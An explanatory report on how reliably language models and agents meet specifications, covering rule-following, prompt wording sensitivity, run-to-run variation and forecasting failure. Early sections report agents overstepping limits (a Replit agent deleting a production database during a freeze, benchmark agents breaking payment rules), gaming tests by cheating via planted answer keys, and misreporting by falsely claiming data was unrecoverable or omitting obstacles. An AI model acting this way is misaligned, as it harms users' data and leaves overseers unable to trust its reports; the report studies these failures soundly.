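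Models can also become less likely to follow a standing instruction as a session goes on. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, models had to keep to rules on matters such as style and format over 50 turns of conversation. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11 per cent with a single rule and by more than 38 per cent with several. In an earlier test with requirements scattered through a conversation, repeating them all at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points. The models had evidently failed to find or take into account many requirements that they were able to follow.

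### Stated limits that agents broke

The rule in the PocketOS case was worded for Git commands, so it arguably didn't cover the deletion. In an earlier case, the instruction more clearly covered the deletion. In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his public account, it deleted the production database anyway and then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones.

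*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break a rule that prevents them from finishing a task. It has 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations. In one kind of scenario, an agent must send a batch of payments, but the finance procedure requires two signatures and one payment has only one. The user is away and nobody else can give permission, so the agent can either follow the rule and report that the work is unfinished, or break the rule and finish.

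In tests by Lee and colleagues, 12 openly available models broke a rule in 4.7 per cent of runs on average when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2 per cent when it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. When the researchers then told the models to finish the task and sent them back to work if they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent respectively.

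The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. When they were under pressure to finish, 98.3 per cent of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason. Half of the violations that appeared only under pressure happened before the software had sent the agent back even once, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them.

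Models differed widely. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM-5.3 broke it in 1.0 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent. The scenarios are also harder than ordinary work, since no action could both finish the task and keep the rule. Still, they may explain why Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents follow their context files so well. An instruction to use a certain tool rarely prevents an agent from finishing, but a limit may. Users who care about a limit should therefore state it in the request itself and say that it outranks completing the task.

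Agents also break rules to score well on tests. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments and planted a way to cheat in each. For example, an agent that had to work out where a photograph was taken could find a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Most assignments implied that the work should be honest but didn't list what was forbidden, so these figures largely measure how often agents violated unstated requirements.

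One category comes closer to measuring how often agents break a stated ban. Agents do calculations in a timed interview that forbids code, and using code or reading a planted answer key counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 10 per cent of these episodes, Claude Fable 5.1 in 43 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in all of them.

Phan and colleagues also added a reminder to the assignments, either "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. An agent may also break a rule it has just stated. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command.

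Developers can reduce some of these failures through training. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test based on an incident in which agents had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. On hard or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But GPT-6 Astra still had an overall cheating rate of 47 per cent in CheatBench, so a model that always respects one kind of limit can still break others.

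Better instructions can help too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The remaining ones are hard for users to notice because a report that omits the missing file can look just like a report on finished work.

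## How much results change with wording and repetition

A model that satisfies a specification once may fail to satisfy it when someone rewords the prompt or runs it again. The third premise of the argument for unchecked outputs rules this out, provided the new wording is equivalent to the old.

Two prompts are equivalent here if they have the same S, meaning that the same outputs satisfy both. A small rewording can break that equivalence. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) compares "We met at the club" with "We met at the nightclub", which differ in meaning if the club is, say, a sports club. "Delete the old branches" likewise looks like a paraphrase of "Delete the stale branches", but a branch created two years ago and changed yesterday is old without being stale. A model should treat those two requests differently, so a change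 in results counts against the premise only if the prompts are equivalent.

### Early findings on format and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to the research review in Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead. Across more than 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks, the choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

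Larger models of that period were no more consistent across prompts. Sadrieh cites a 2024 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which the 70B version of Llama 2 scored only 9.4 per cent with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. Its scores varied slightly more from prompt to prompt than those of the 7B version.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested an even smaller change. Prompts for multiple-choice tests often begin with a few solved examples. The researchers tried 30 ways of separating these examples, such as a comma, a hash sign or a new line, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of the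 three models in first place by choosing the separator.

Larger models weren't more consistent either. On a common-sense test, the gap was 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 points for the 70B model. GPT-4o had the largest MMLU gap, 45.6 points, scoring 78.6 per cent with "@" between the examples and 33.0 per cent with "?".

The gap between the best and worst of 30 separators depends heavily on a single bad one. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Someone who picked a separator at random would usually lose far less than 45 points.

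These prompts may also have differed in clarity. A separator marks where one example stops and the next begins, and a question mark does this badly in a list of questions. Qwen2.5 7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU when the prompt specified which separator it used, so some of the sensitivity may have been due to missing information. All of these models date from 2024.

### How much of the variation comes from the scoring

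Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers mark the answers. Many multiple-choice tests ignore what the model writes and count the option it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Other tests search the written answer for an exact pattern. Either method can miss a right answer that the model gives, or would have given, in a form the researchers didn't expect.

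The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates with different instructions, answer labels and ways of asking for a response. The researchers scored the responses once with the usual automatic methods and once with a language model as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

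On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when the judge scored the answers, and a different judge gave almost the same result.

The ranking of the models also became steadier, though not on every benchmark. For the four openly available models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the much harder GPQA Diamond. On a mathematics benchmark, the automatic scorer could already recognise different forms of the same expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

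For some users, though, a correct answer in an unexpected form is a failure. If another program reads the output, the form is one of the requirements, as it was for the GPT-6 Astra answers that put an entry in the wrong place. A lenient judge measures whether the content is correct, so rigid matching can better measure whether such a program could have used the answer.

People also checked the judge's verdicts. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions that got the same verdict under every template.

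| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52 |
| All six | | 73 |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that wording has little effect. But on the other 27 per cent of questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The 73 per cent also includes questions that the model got wrong every time, so the share it got right with every template is lower than 73 per cent.

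Models can be more consistent than people when questions about values are reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, while people did so about 85 per cent of the time.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

A standard deviation of half a point and a flip on every fourth question may seem incompatible, but flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. A model's verdict never changes on 730 of them, and on the other 270 it is right under half of all wordings. If the flips are independent, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of

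√(270 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.2

or about 0.8 of a percentage point. On ARC-Challenge, the seven models' standard deviations under the judge were between 0.5 and 2.0 points.

Sadrieh measured this effect in four models from two families. On average, 54 per cent of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between the wording and the question, and on some tasks the share was more than 70 per cent. A wording that helped with one question hurt with another, and hardly any wording was best or worst throughout. A team that tests ten prompts and keeps the best one will therefore improve its average result without making individual answers much more reliable.

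Which of the two figures matters depends on the user. A company that sorts a million customer emails cares mostly about the average. A programmer who asks an agent to clean up one repository gets one answer to one wording, so the average is less useful to them.

### A proposed mechanism

Nobody has fully explained why wording has this effect. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial account. A language model passes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers, h. Let Δh be the difference between the lists for two prompts with the same meaning, and let g be the gradient, which measures how strongly the probability p of the right next token responds to small changes in h. For small differences, approximately,

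|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. If Δh shrank towards zero, the two prompts would have to produce nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu found that the language models they tested moved equivalent prompts farther apart. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. When Liu and Chu forced that distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

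The explanation has gaps. A high upper limit on the difference in output doesn't mean the difference is large, and the approximation is least accurate when Δh is large, the case the argument most depends on. Forcing two internal states to be equal would also make the outputs more alike, whatever had made the states differ. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use.

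Liu and Chu also found that typing errors moved the model's internal representation furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, while replacing words with synonyms moved it least. They suggest that typing errors have the largest effect because they change how the model splits a word into tokens.

### Attempts to remove the sensitivity

To reduce the influence of any one wording, developers can put the same question to the model in several wordings and combine the answers. This takes several times as much computation, and it doesn't suit an agent that might do something irreversible, such as deleting a file, in response to the first wording. Developers can also search for a better wording, but they have to repeat the search for each new task. Wahle trained models on different types of paraphrase and had them reword instructions, which improved results by an average of about 6 per cent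 on writing titles, completing texts and summarising.

Training could solve the problem more permanently. The simplest method is to train a model on many wordings of each instruction, but Sadrieh found that the wordings interfere with one another. For 57 per cent of the model's parameters, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, which cancels out about a fifth of their size.

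Sadrieh's two methods keep only the adjustments to each parameter that go in the majority direction. In models where every parameter could be trained, they achieved the largest reduction in variance on individual questions, nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. Adding more wordings raised accuracy the most, but neither that nor two more elaborate methods from earlier research reliably made individual answers more consistent.

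### Reworded tasks for agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The researchers then divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording.

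Rewording the tasks hurt most leading models only a little on τ-bench, but it hurt several a good deal on GAIA. The paper's explanation is that a customer service agent has few possible actions, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search, and each later step builds on that search. If this is right, wording matters most in open-ended work, where complete specifications are also hardest to write.

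The agents coped better with tool failures than with rewording. In some runs, the researchers made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, and in others they renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models did almost as well as they had without these changes. The newest models were somewhat less sensitive to wording than older ones.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Results vary even when the prompt stays the same. A language model produces text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The software usually picks among them at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. The amount of variation depends on the model. *CogGym* (2026) compared the spread of repeated answers from models at a temperature of 1 with the spread of answers among people. GPT-5.2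 showed 72 per cent of the human variability and Claude Opus 10 per cent.

Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, runs of the same prompt often differ because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, since it rounds away each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Companies process many users' requests together, so the order of the additions can depend on how busy the servers are. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text that follows builds on that choice.

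*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) asked models to choose between two answers to questions about invented words, three times each and at a temperature of zero. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 32 to 36 per cent of the items, while random choice would have given 25 per cent. Rounding may explain only part of this inconsistency. A model that the researchers ran on their own computer, where rounding effects should have been absent, was consistent on only 49 to 58 per cent of items, so something else may have differed between the runs. Rounding might also account for some of the flips in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, because GPT-4.1 mini runs on OpenAI's servers.

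Agents' results also vary because their surroundings respond to them. A web page may change between two runs, and a customer who is asked a different question gives a different answer. Two runs of the same task can therefore diverge after one early difference.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at a temperature of zero wherever the model supported it. All 15 models had low outcome consistency, meaning they often failed tasks they could solve. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

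Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Smaller models may also score well partly because an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Rare errors on easy tasks are a particular problem for anyone who wants to stop checking, because these tasks seem the safest to leave unchecked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current models make such errors on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question involves looking at a picture of coffee mugs and counting those in front that have no steam rising from them.

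The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score of the five on this stricter measure, at 92.4 per cent.

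All five models solved every family at least once, so they clearly had the necessary ability. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 7.6 points for the steadiest of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least steady.

These rates would be too pessimistic for easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The variants also go beyond rewording, since a picture with different objects is a new question. 73 per cent of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. People who work only with text should expect fewer errors of this kind.

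### Agents that must succeed every time

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how agents do when every run has to succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Agents attempted each task 20 times from the same starting point, and a program checked that they had changed the right records and no others. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on completing 45 audit documents from a client's files, eight times each. A document passed only if it met all of the roughly ten criteria that licensed auditors had chosen.

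The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of an agent's successes that came from tasks it failed at least once.

| Benchmark and agent | Average success (per cent) | Tasks solved on every run (per cent) | Successes on tasks it also failed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 20 |
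| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7 | 10.9 | 79 |
| Audit documents, 8 runs | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 44 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 31 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 13 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 18 | 36 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 score almost the same on Thinkingbox when each task is run once, but GPT-6 Astra is more consistent across repeated runs. It solved nearly half of the tasks every time. Kimi K3 solved 93.9 per cent of them at least once but only 17.6 per cent every time, so one success gives a user little reason to trust its next run.

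These agents are much steadier than the power rule predicts from their averages. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5 per cent chance of solving every task, it would solve only about 0.03 per cent of them 20 times in a row. It did so for 47.5 per cent, because its chance of success is close to 1 on many tasks and low on others. Claude Opus 5.5 always passed 20 of the 45 audit documents, sometimes passed 19 and never passed six. A user would have to run each document repeatedly and check the results to find out which 20 always passed.

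A model that is steady at one job may be erratic at another. GPT-6 Astra was the steadiest of the four agents in the table on Thinkingbox but one of the least steady on audit documents, even though the audit test gave agents fewer chances to slip, with eight runs instead of 20. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, shows a similar pattern within a single benchmark. GLM-5.3-Flash was fairly steady on tasks where it should have gone ahead and unreliable on those where it should have stopped, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse.

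Some of the variation on Thinkingbox comes from incomplete requests. Its simulated customers leave facts out of their opening message and reveal them only if asked, so a run can fail because the agent didn't ask. The audit tasks specify more in advance because each document template lists the procedures to perform, but the clients' files still contain some ambiguities. Even on the audit tasks, the best agent failed at least one run in eight on more than half of the documents.

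A failed run may also look no different from a successful one. In many failed runs on Thinkingbox, the agent made valid changes to the records and then ended normally, so neither its final message nor its list of actions would have revealed the error.

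## How well failure can be predicted from the input alone

A fuller specification usually raises the average success rate, but a user deciding which outputs to check needs a forecast for each one, made from the input before the model runs. The accuracy of this forecast depends partly on the forecaster and partly on how much the model's results vary on the same input.

### Explained variance, AUROC and calibration

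Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. It is 0 if the forecast gives every output the average success rate and 1 if the forecast is always exactly right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

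For calibration, researchers often report the average gap between the forecast and actual success rates.

### The ceiling on forecasts from the input

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the success rate of one input over many runs. Outcomes vary because p differs from input to input, and also because runs of the same input can end differently, for the reasons given in the previous section. The total variance is the sum of the two:

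variance of outcomes = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

A forecaster who sees only the input must give every run of that input the same forecast. The best forecast is p, which accounts for all of the variance of p across inputs and none of the randomness between runs of the same input. The highest possible R² is therefore the variance of p divided by the variance of outcomes.

Suppose that half of a user's tasks succeed 90 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent. The average is 75 per cent, so the variance of outcomes is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Each success rate is 0.15 away from the average, so the variance of p is 0.15² = 0.0225. Even a forecaster who knows both rates perfectly explains only

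0.0225 / 0.1875 = 12 per cent

of the variance. To find the AUROC, take 100 runs of each kind. The easier tasks produce 90 successes and 10 failures, and the harder ones produce 60 successes and 40 failures. So 60 per cent of the successes come from easier tasks, and 80 per cent of the failures come from harder ones. The forecaster ranks a pair correctly when the success is from an easier task and the failure from a harder one, which happens in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of pairs. In another 44 per cent, both runs have the same forecast. The AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

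These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they are useful because a user who checks only the harder tasks will see 40 of the 50 failures. But one in ten of the unchecked outputs still fails, and no one can tell from the input which ones.

Averages are much easier to predict than single outcomes. If the user runs each task 625 times and the forecaster predicts its average score, the variance from randomness within each task shrinks by a factor of 625. Knowing the same two rates then explains about 99 per cent of the variance in average scores.

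The ceiling also depends on how much success rates vary across tasks. It is 100 per cent for the steady agent described earlier, which always solves the same third of its tasks and never solves the rest, and zero for the erratic agent, which solves each task one time in three.

### How high the ceiling is for coding agents

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variance in coding agents' outcomes was between tasks and how much was between attempts at the same task. They used 147,002 runs from four pairings of a model with a harness, in which the agents attempted many of the tasks several times. Depending on the pairing, 71 to 82 per cent of the variance was between tasks. The agents therefore tended to get the same result each time they attempted a task, so a forecaster who knew each task's success rate could predict most outcomes.

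In the largest of the four collections, the researchers used half of each task's runs to calculate its success rate, then used that rate to predict the results of the other half, with an AUROC of 0.97. But this method requires having already checked several outputs of the same task, which a user with a new task can't do.

Predictions from the issue's text were far weaker. A model using eight simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it contained code or an error message, had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.57. A model using a numerical summary of the text's meaning reached 0.62. The researchers tested both models on repositories not in the training data.

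Watching the start of a run added little to the predictions. After 20,000 tokens, 88 per cent of the active runs in the largest collection had already tested some code. Yet the researchers could not tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of about 0.50 in all four settings. In the largest collection, the AUROC rose only to 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, by which point most runs had finished. In a simulation with a limited token budget, restarting the runs with the worst forecasts solved fewer tasks than letting every run continue.

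A task's success rate also depends on the agent. On 7,102 shared tasks, the model Qwen3.5 solved 47.3 per cent in the SWE-agent harness and 33.2 per cent in OpenHands. The rank correlation between the tasks' success rates in the two harnesses was 0.67, so tasks that were hard in one tended to be hard in the other, but with many exceptions.

### Forecasts from a task's description

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested how much better forecasts become with more information about a task. They used item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations, in which

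chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The agent's ability comes from its results on other tasks. To estimate the difficulty of a new task, language models rated it on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. The table gives the AUROC on four coding benchmarks. In the last column, the difficulty comes from the agents' actual results, including the ones to be predicted.

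| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Task description | Description, repository, tests and solution | Actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The first column shows that a forecast can score about 0.7 without any information about the task, because the test mixes many agents and the forecast can rank strong agents' successes above weak agents' failures. Adding the task description raised the score by at most 0.07, and did not raise it at all on GSO, a benchmark of making programs faster.

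Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied this problem using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because the forecasts could distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. That doesn't help a user who has already chosen an agent. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.81, but these forecasts still can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

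They therefore also measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within benchmarks. Their best method reached 0.40 when it had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. The length of the task's text alone had a correlation of about 0.1, so length barely predicts difficulty.

### Wording compared with the structure of the task

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) compares the prompt with other features of a task as predictors of success. It uses 45,769 coding tasks that the model Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted in OpenHands, an average of about five times each. The model solved half of the tasks every time, about a third never, and the remaining 17.7 per cent in only some runs. The table shows how well each group of features predicted whether at least one run would succeed,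 and how much of the variance in success rates it explained.

| Features used | AUROC | Variance in success rates explained (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Repository | 0.84 | 35.0 |
| Correct solution | 0.85 | 37.5 |
| Repository and solution | 0.86 | 40.1 |
| All three | 0.86 | 40.6 |

The most informative features were the number of lines the correct solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits, and how far apart those places are. A user can't know any of these until somebody has solved the task.

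Repository features, such as the number of files and folders, are available in advance, but their score may be too high. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, with about 29 tasks per repository on average, so many test tasks came from repositories that were also in the training data. A repository's size and layout can then identify it, which lets the predictor learn how often the agent succeeds there. Srinivasan and colleagues prevented this by putting each repository's tasks in only the training data or only the test data.

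The prompt features measure length, sentence structure and possible grammatical ambiguity, such as a pronoun that could refer to two nouns. None measures whether the issue omits a fact, so the low score for prompts doesn't show that completeness is unimportant either.

Wording influenced the forecast most for tasks of middling difficulty. When the predicted chance of success was close to the average, a prompt feature was among the five strongest influences 70 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the easiest tasks and 7 per cent for the hardest. A vague pronoun is unlikely to matter if the repair is trivial or far beyond the agent.

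All of these coding studies judge results by the benchmark's checks, which may not cover everything developers care about. A good issue description could therefore predict whether developers accept an agent's change better than it predicts whether the change passes tests, but these results can't confirm that.

### Assessors and demand ratings

An assessor is a separate model trained to predict, from the input, whether a particular AI system will succeed. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested simple assessors on 41 language models and a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Most of the assessors did little better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

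PredictaBoard also measures how useful an assessor is to someone who wants to rely on unchecked answers. The user sets a target accuracy, such as 90 per cent, and accepts only questions with a forecast high enough to meet it. A better assessor lets the user accept more questions. With a target of 80 per cent, the user could accept a good share of the questions when using the best pairs of model and assessor. This isn't surprising, since the best model was right 75 per cent of the time anyway. The share dropped sharply at 90 per cent, and above 95 per cent it was close to zero for every assessor.

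People are not much better at predicting failure from the input. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly did only slightly better than random guessing.

Better descriptions of what a question demands improve the forecasts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess. The team then used these ratings to train an assessor for each of 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1.

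| Questions to be predicted | AUROC | Average calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 1 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 |

These scores are higher than PredictaBoard's partly because the features are better, and probably also because the questions range from very easy to very hard. That range increases the variance of p, which raises the ceiling. A user whose questions are all about equally hard should expect less accurate forecasts.

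Suppose that a forecast has an AUROC of 0.84, that 10 per cent of outputs fail, and that the forecast scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. A user who checks the riskiest fifth of the outputs will find about 65 per cent of the failures, and the failure rate among the unchecked outputs will be about 4.4 per cent. That is a large reduction for checking only a fifth of the outputs, but it leaves more than a third of the failures undetected.

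### Reading the model's internal state

A forecaster with access to a model's internals can use them as well as the question's text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity after it processed a question but before it began to answer. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these internal values, to predict whether the answer would be correct. They tested models from three openly available families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other kinds of factual question, and they outperformed both the models' stated confidence and forecasters without access to the internals.

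Failure is harder to predict from the input when a model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, set to use long reasoning. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 in predicting whether the majority of five answers would be correct, and a more flexible probe reached 0.76. One likely reason for the difficulty is that much of the computation that determines the answer happens after the probe's reading. Agents' failures are probably even harder to predict, since they also depend on files and web pages the agents haven't opened yet.

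A low forecast from a probe may mean that the model doesn't know the answer, rather than that the specification is incomplete. If a question has one right answer, as a trivia question does, adding requirements to it won't help.

### Forecasts from the wording of a prompt

*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that wording alone explained more variance than Al-Haque and Johnson found. In the experiment, five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sorted 625 software requirements into functional ones, which concern what a system does, and non-functional ones, which concern qualities such as speed or security.

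The researchers started with 100 pairs of definitions of the two classes. For each pair, a language model wrote 90 paraphrases, with instructions to raise, lower or preserve one of 30 linguistic measures, such as sentence length. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The researchers then predicted the score of each of the 9,000 resulting prompts from 124 features of its language. Their best predictor had an R² between 0.38 and 0.42, depending on how they scored the classifications. Prompts with many compound nouns, long words and lists joined by "and" tended to score lower.

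Predicting a prompt's average score is much easier than predicting whether one output will fail, because averaging over 625 classifications removes most of the randomness. In the earlier example, averaging on that scale raised the ceiling from 12 to 99 per cent. A method could achieve an R² of 0.4 for average scores and still hardly be able to predict which of the 625 requirements a model will misclassify.

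The figure may also be inflated. Motger and colleagues tested their predictor on a tenth of the prompts at a time and trained it on the rest. They balanced these groups by linguistic measure and target, but they don't report keeping paraphrases of the same original together. If they didn't, about 81 of each original's 90 paraphrases would have been in the training data on average. The predictor could then do well by matching a prompt to other paraphrases of the same original and using their scores. Testing how well the method works on a new prompt would require keeping all 90 paraphrases of an original out of the training data.

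The study varies wording and tries to hold meaning constant. If the paraphrases were faithful, all 90 versions of a definition were equally complete, so their scores measure prompt sensitivity. The paper doesn't report a check of this, and some paraphrases may have added or lost a detail that affected the result. The study covers one classification task and does not test whether a more complete prompt leads to fewer failures.

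### Defects in written requirements

Software engineers use the term "requirements smells" for signs of trouble in a requirement, such as vague pronouns, subjective words and contradictions. In *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025) cite the long-held view that such defects lead to higher costs, delays and faults when people write the software. They then test experimentally whether the defects also affect language models.

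Researchers wrote 94 requirements for five simple computer games, along with code that implemented 70 of them. They then made versions of 72 requirements that each contained one kind of defect, known as a "smell". GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had to decide whether the code implemented each requirement and, if so, in which lines.

When none of the requirements were defective, the models correctly judged whether the code implemented a requirement about 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every additional 10 per cent of the requirements that were defective. This effect was statistically significant, but the effect on finding the right lines of code was not.

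The kind of defect made a larger difference. GPT-4o was correct on 98 per cent of requirements with defects of sentence structure, such as passive voice or a vague pronoun, and 83 per cent of those with defects of meaning, such as contradictions and ambiguities. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1, at 91 and 86 per cent. This fits the weak results for grammatical features in Al-Haque and Johnson's study. Defects of sentence structure are easy to count, but defects of meaning matter more, and a reader can find them only by understanding the requirement.

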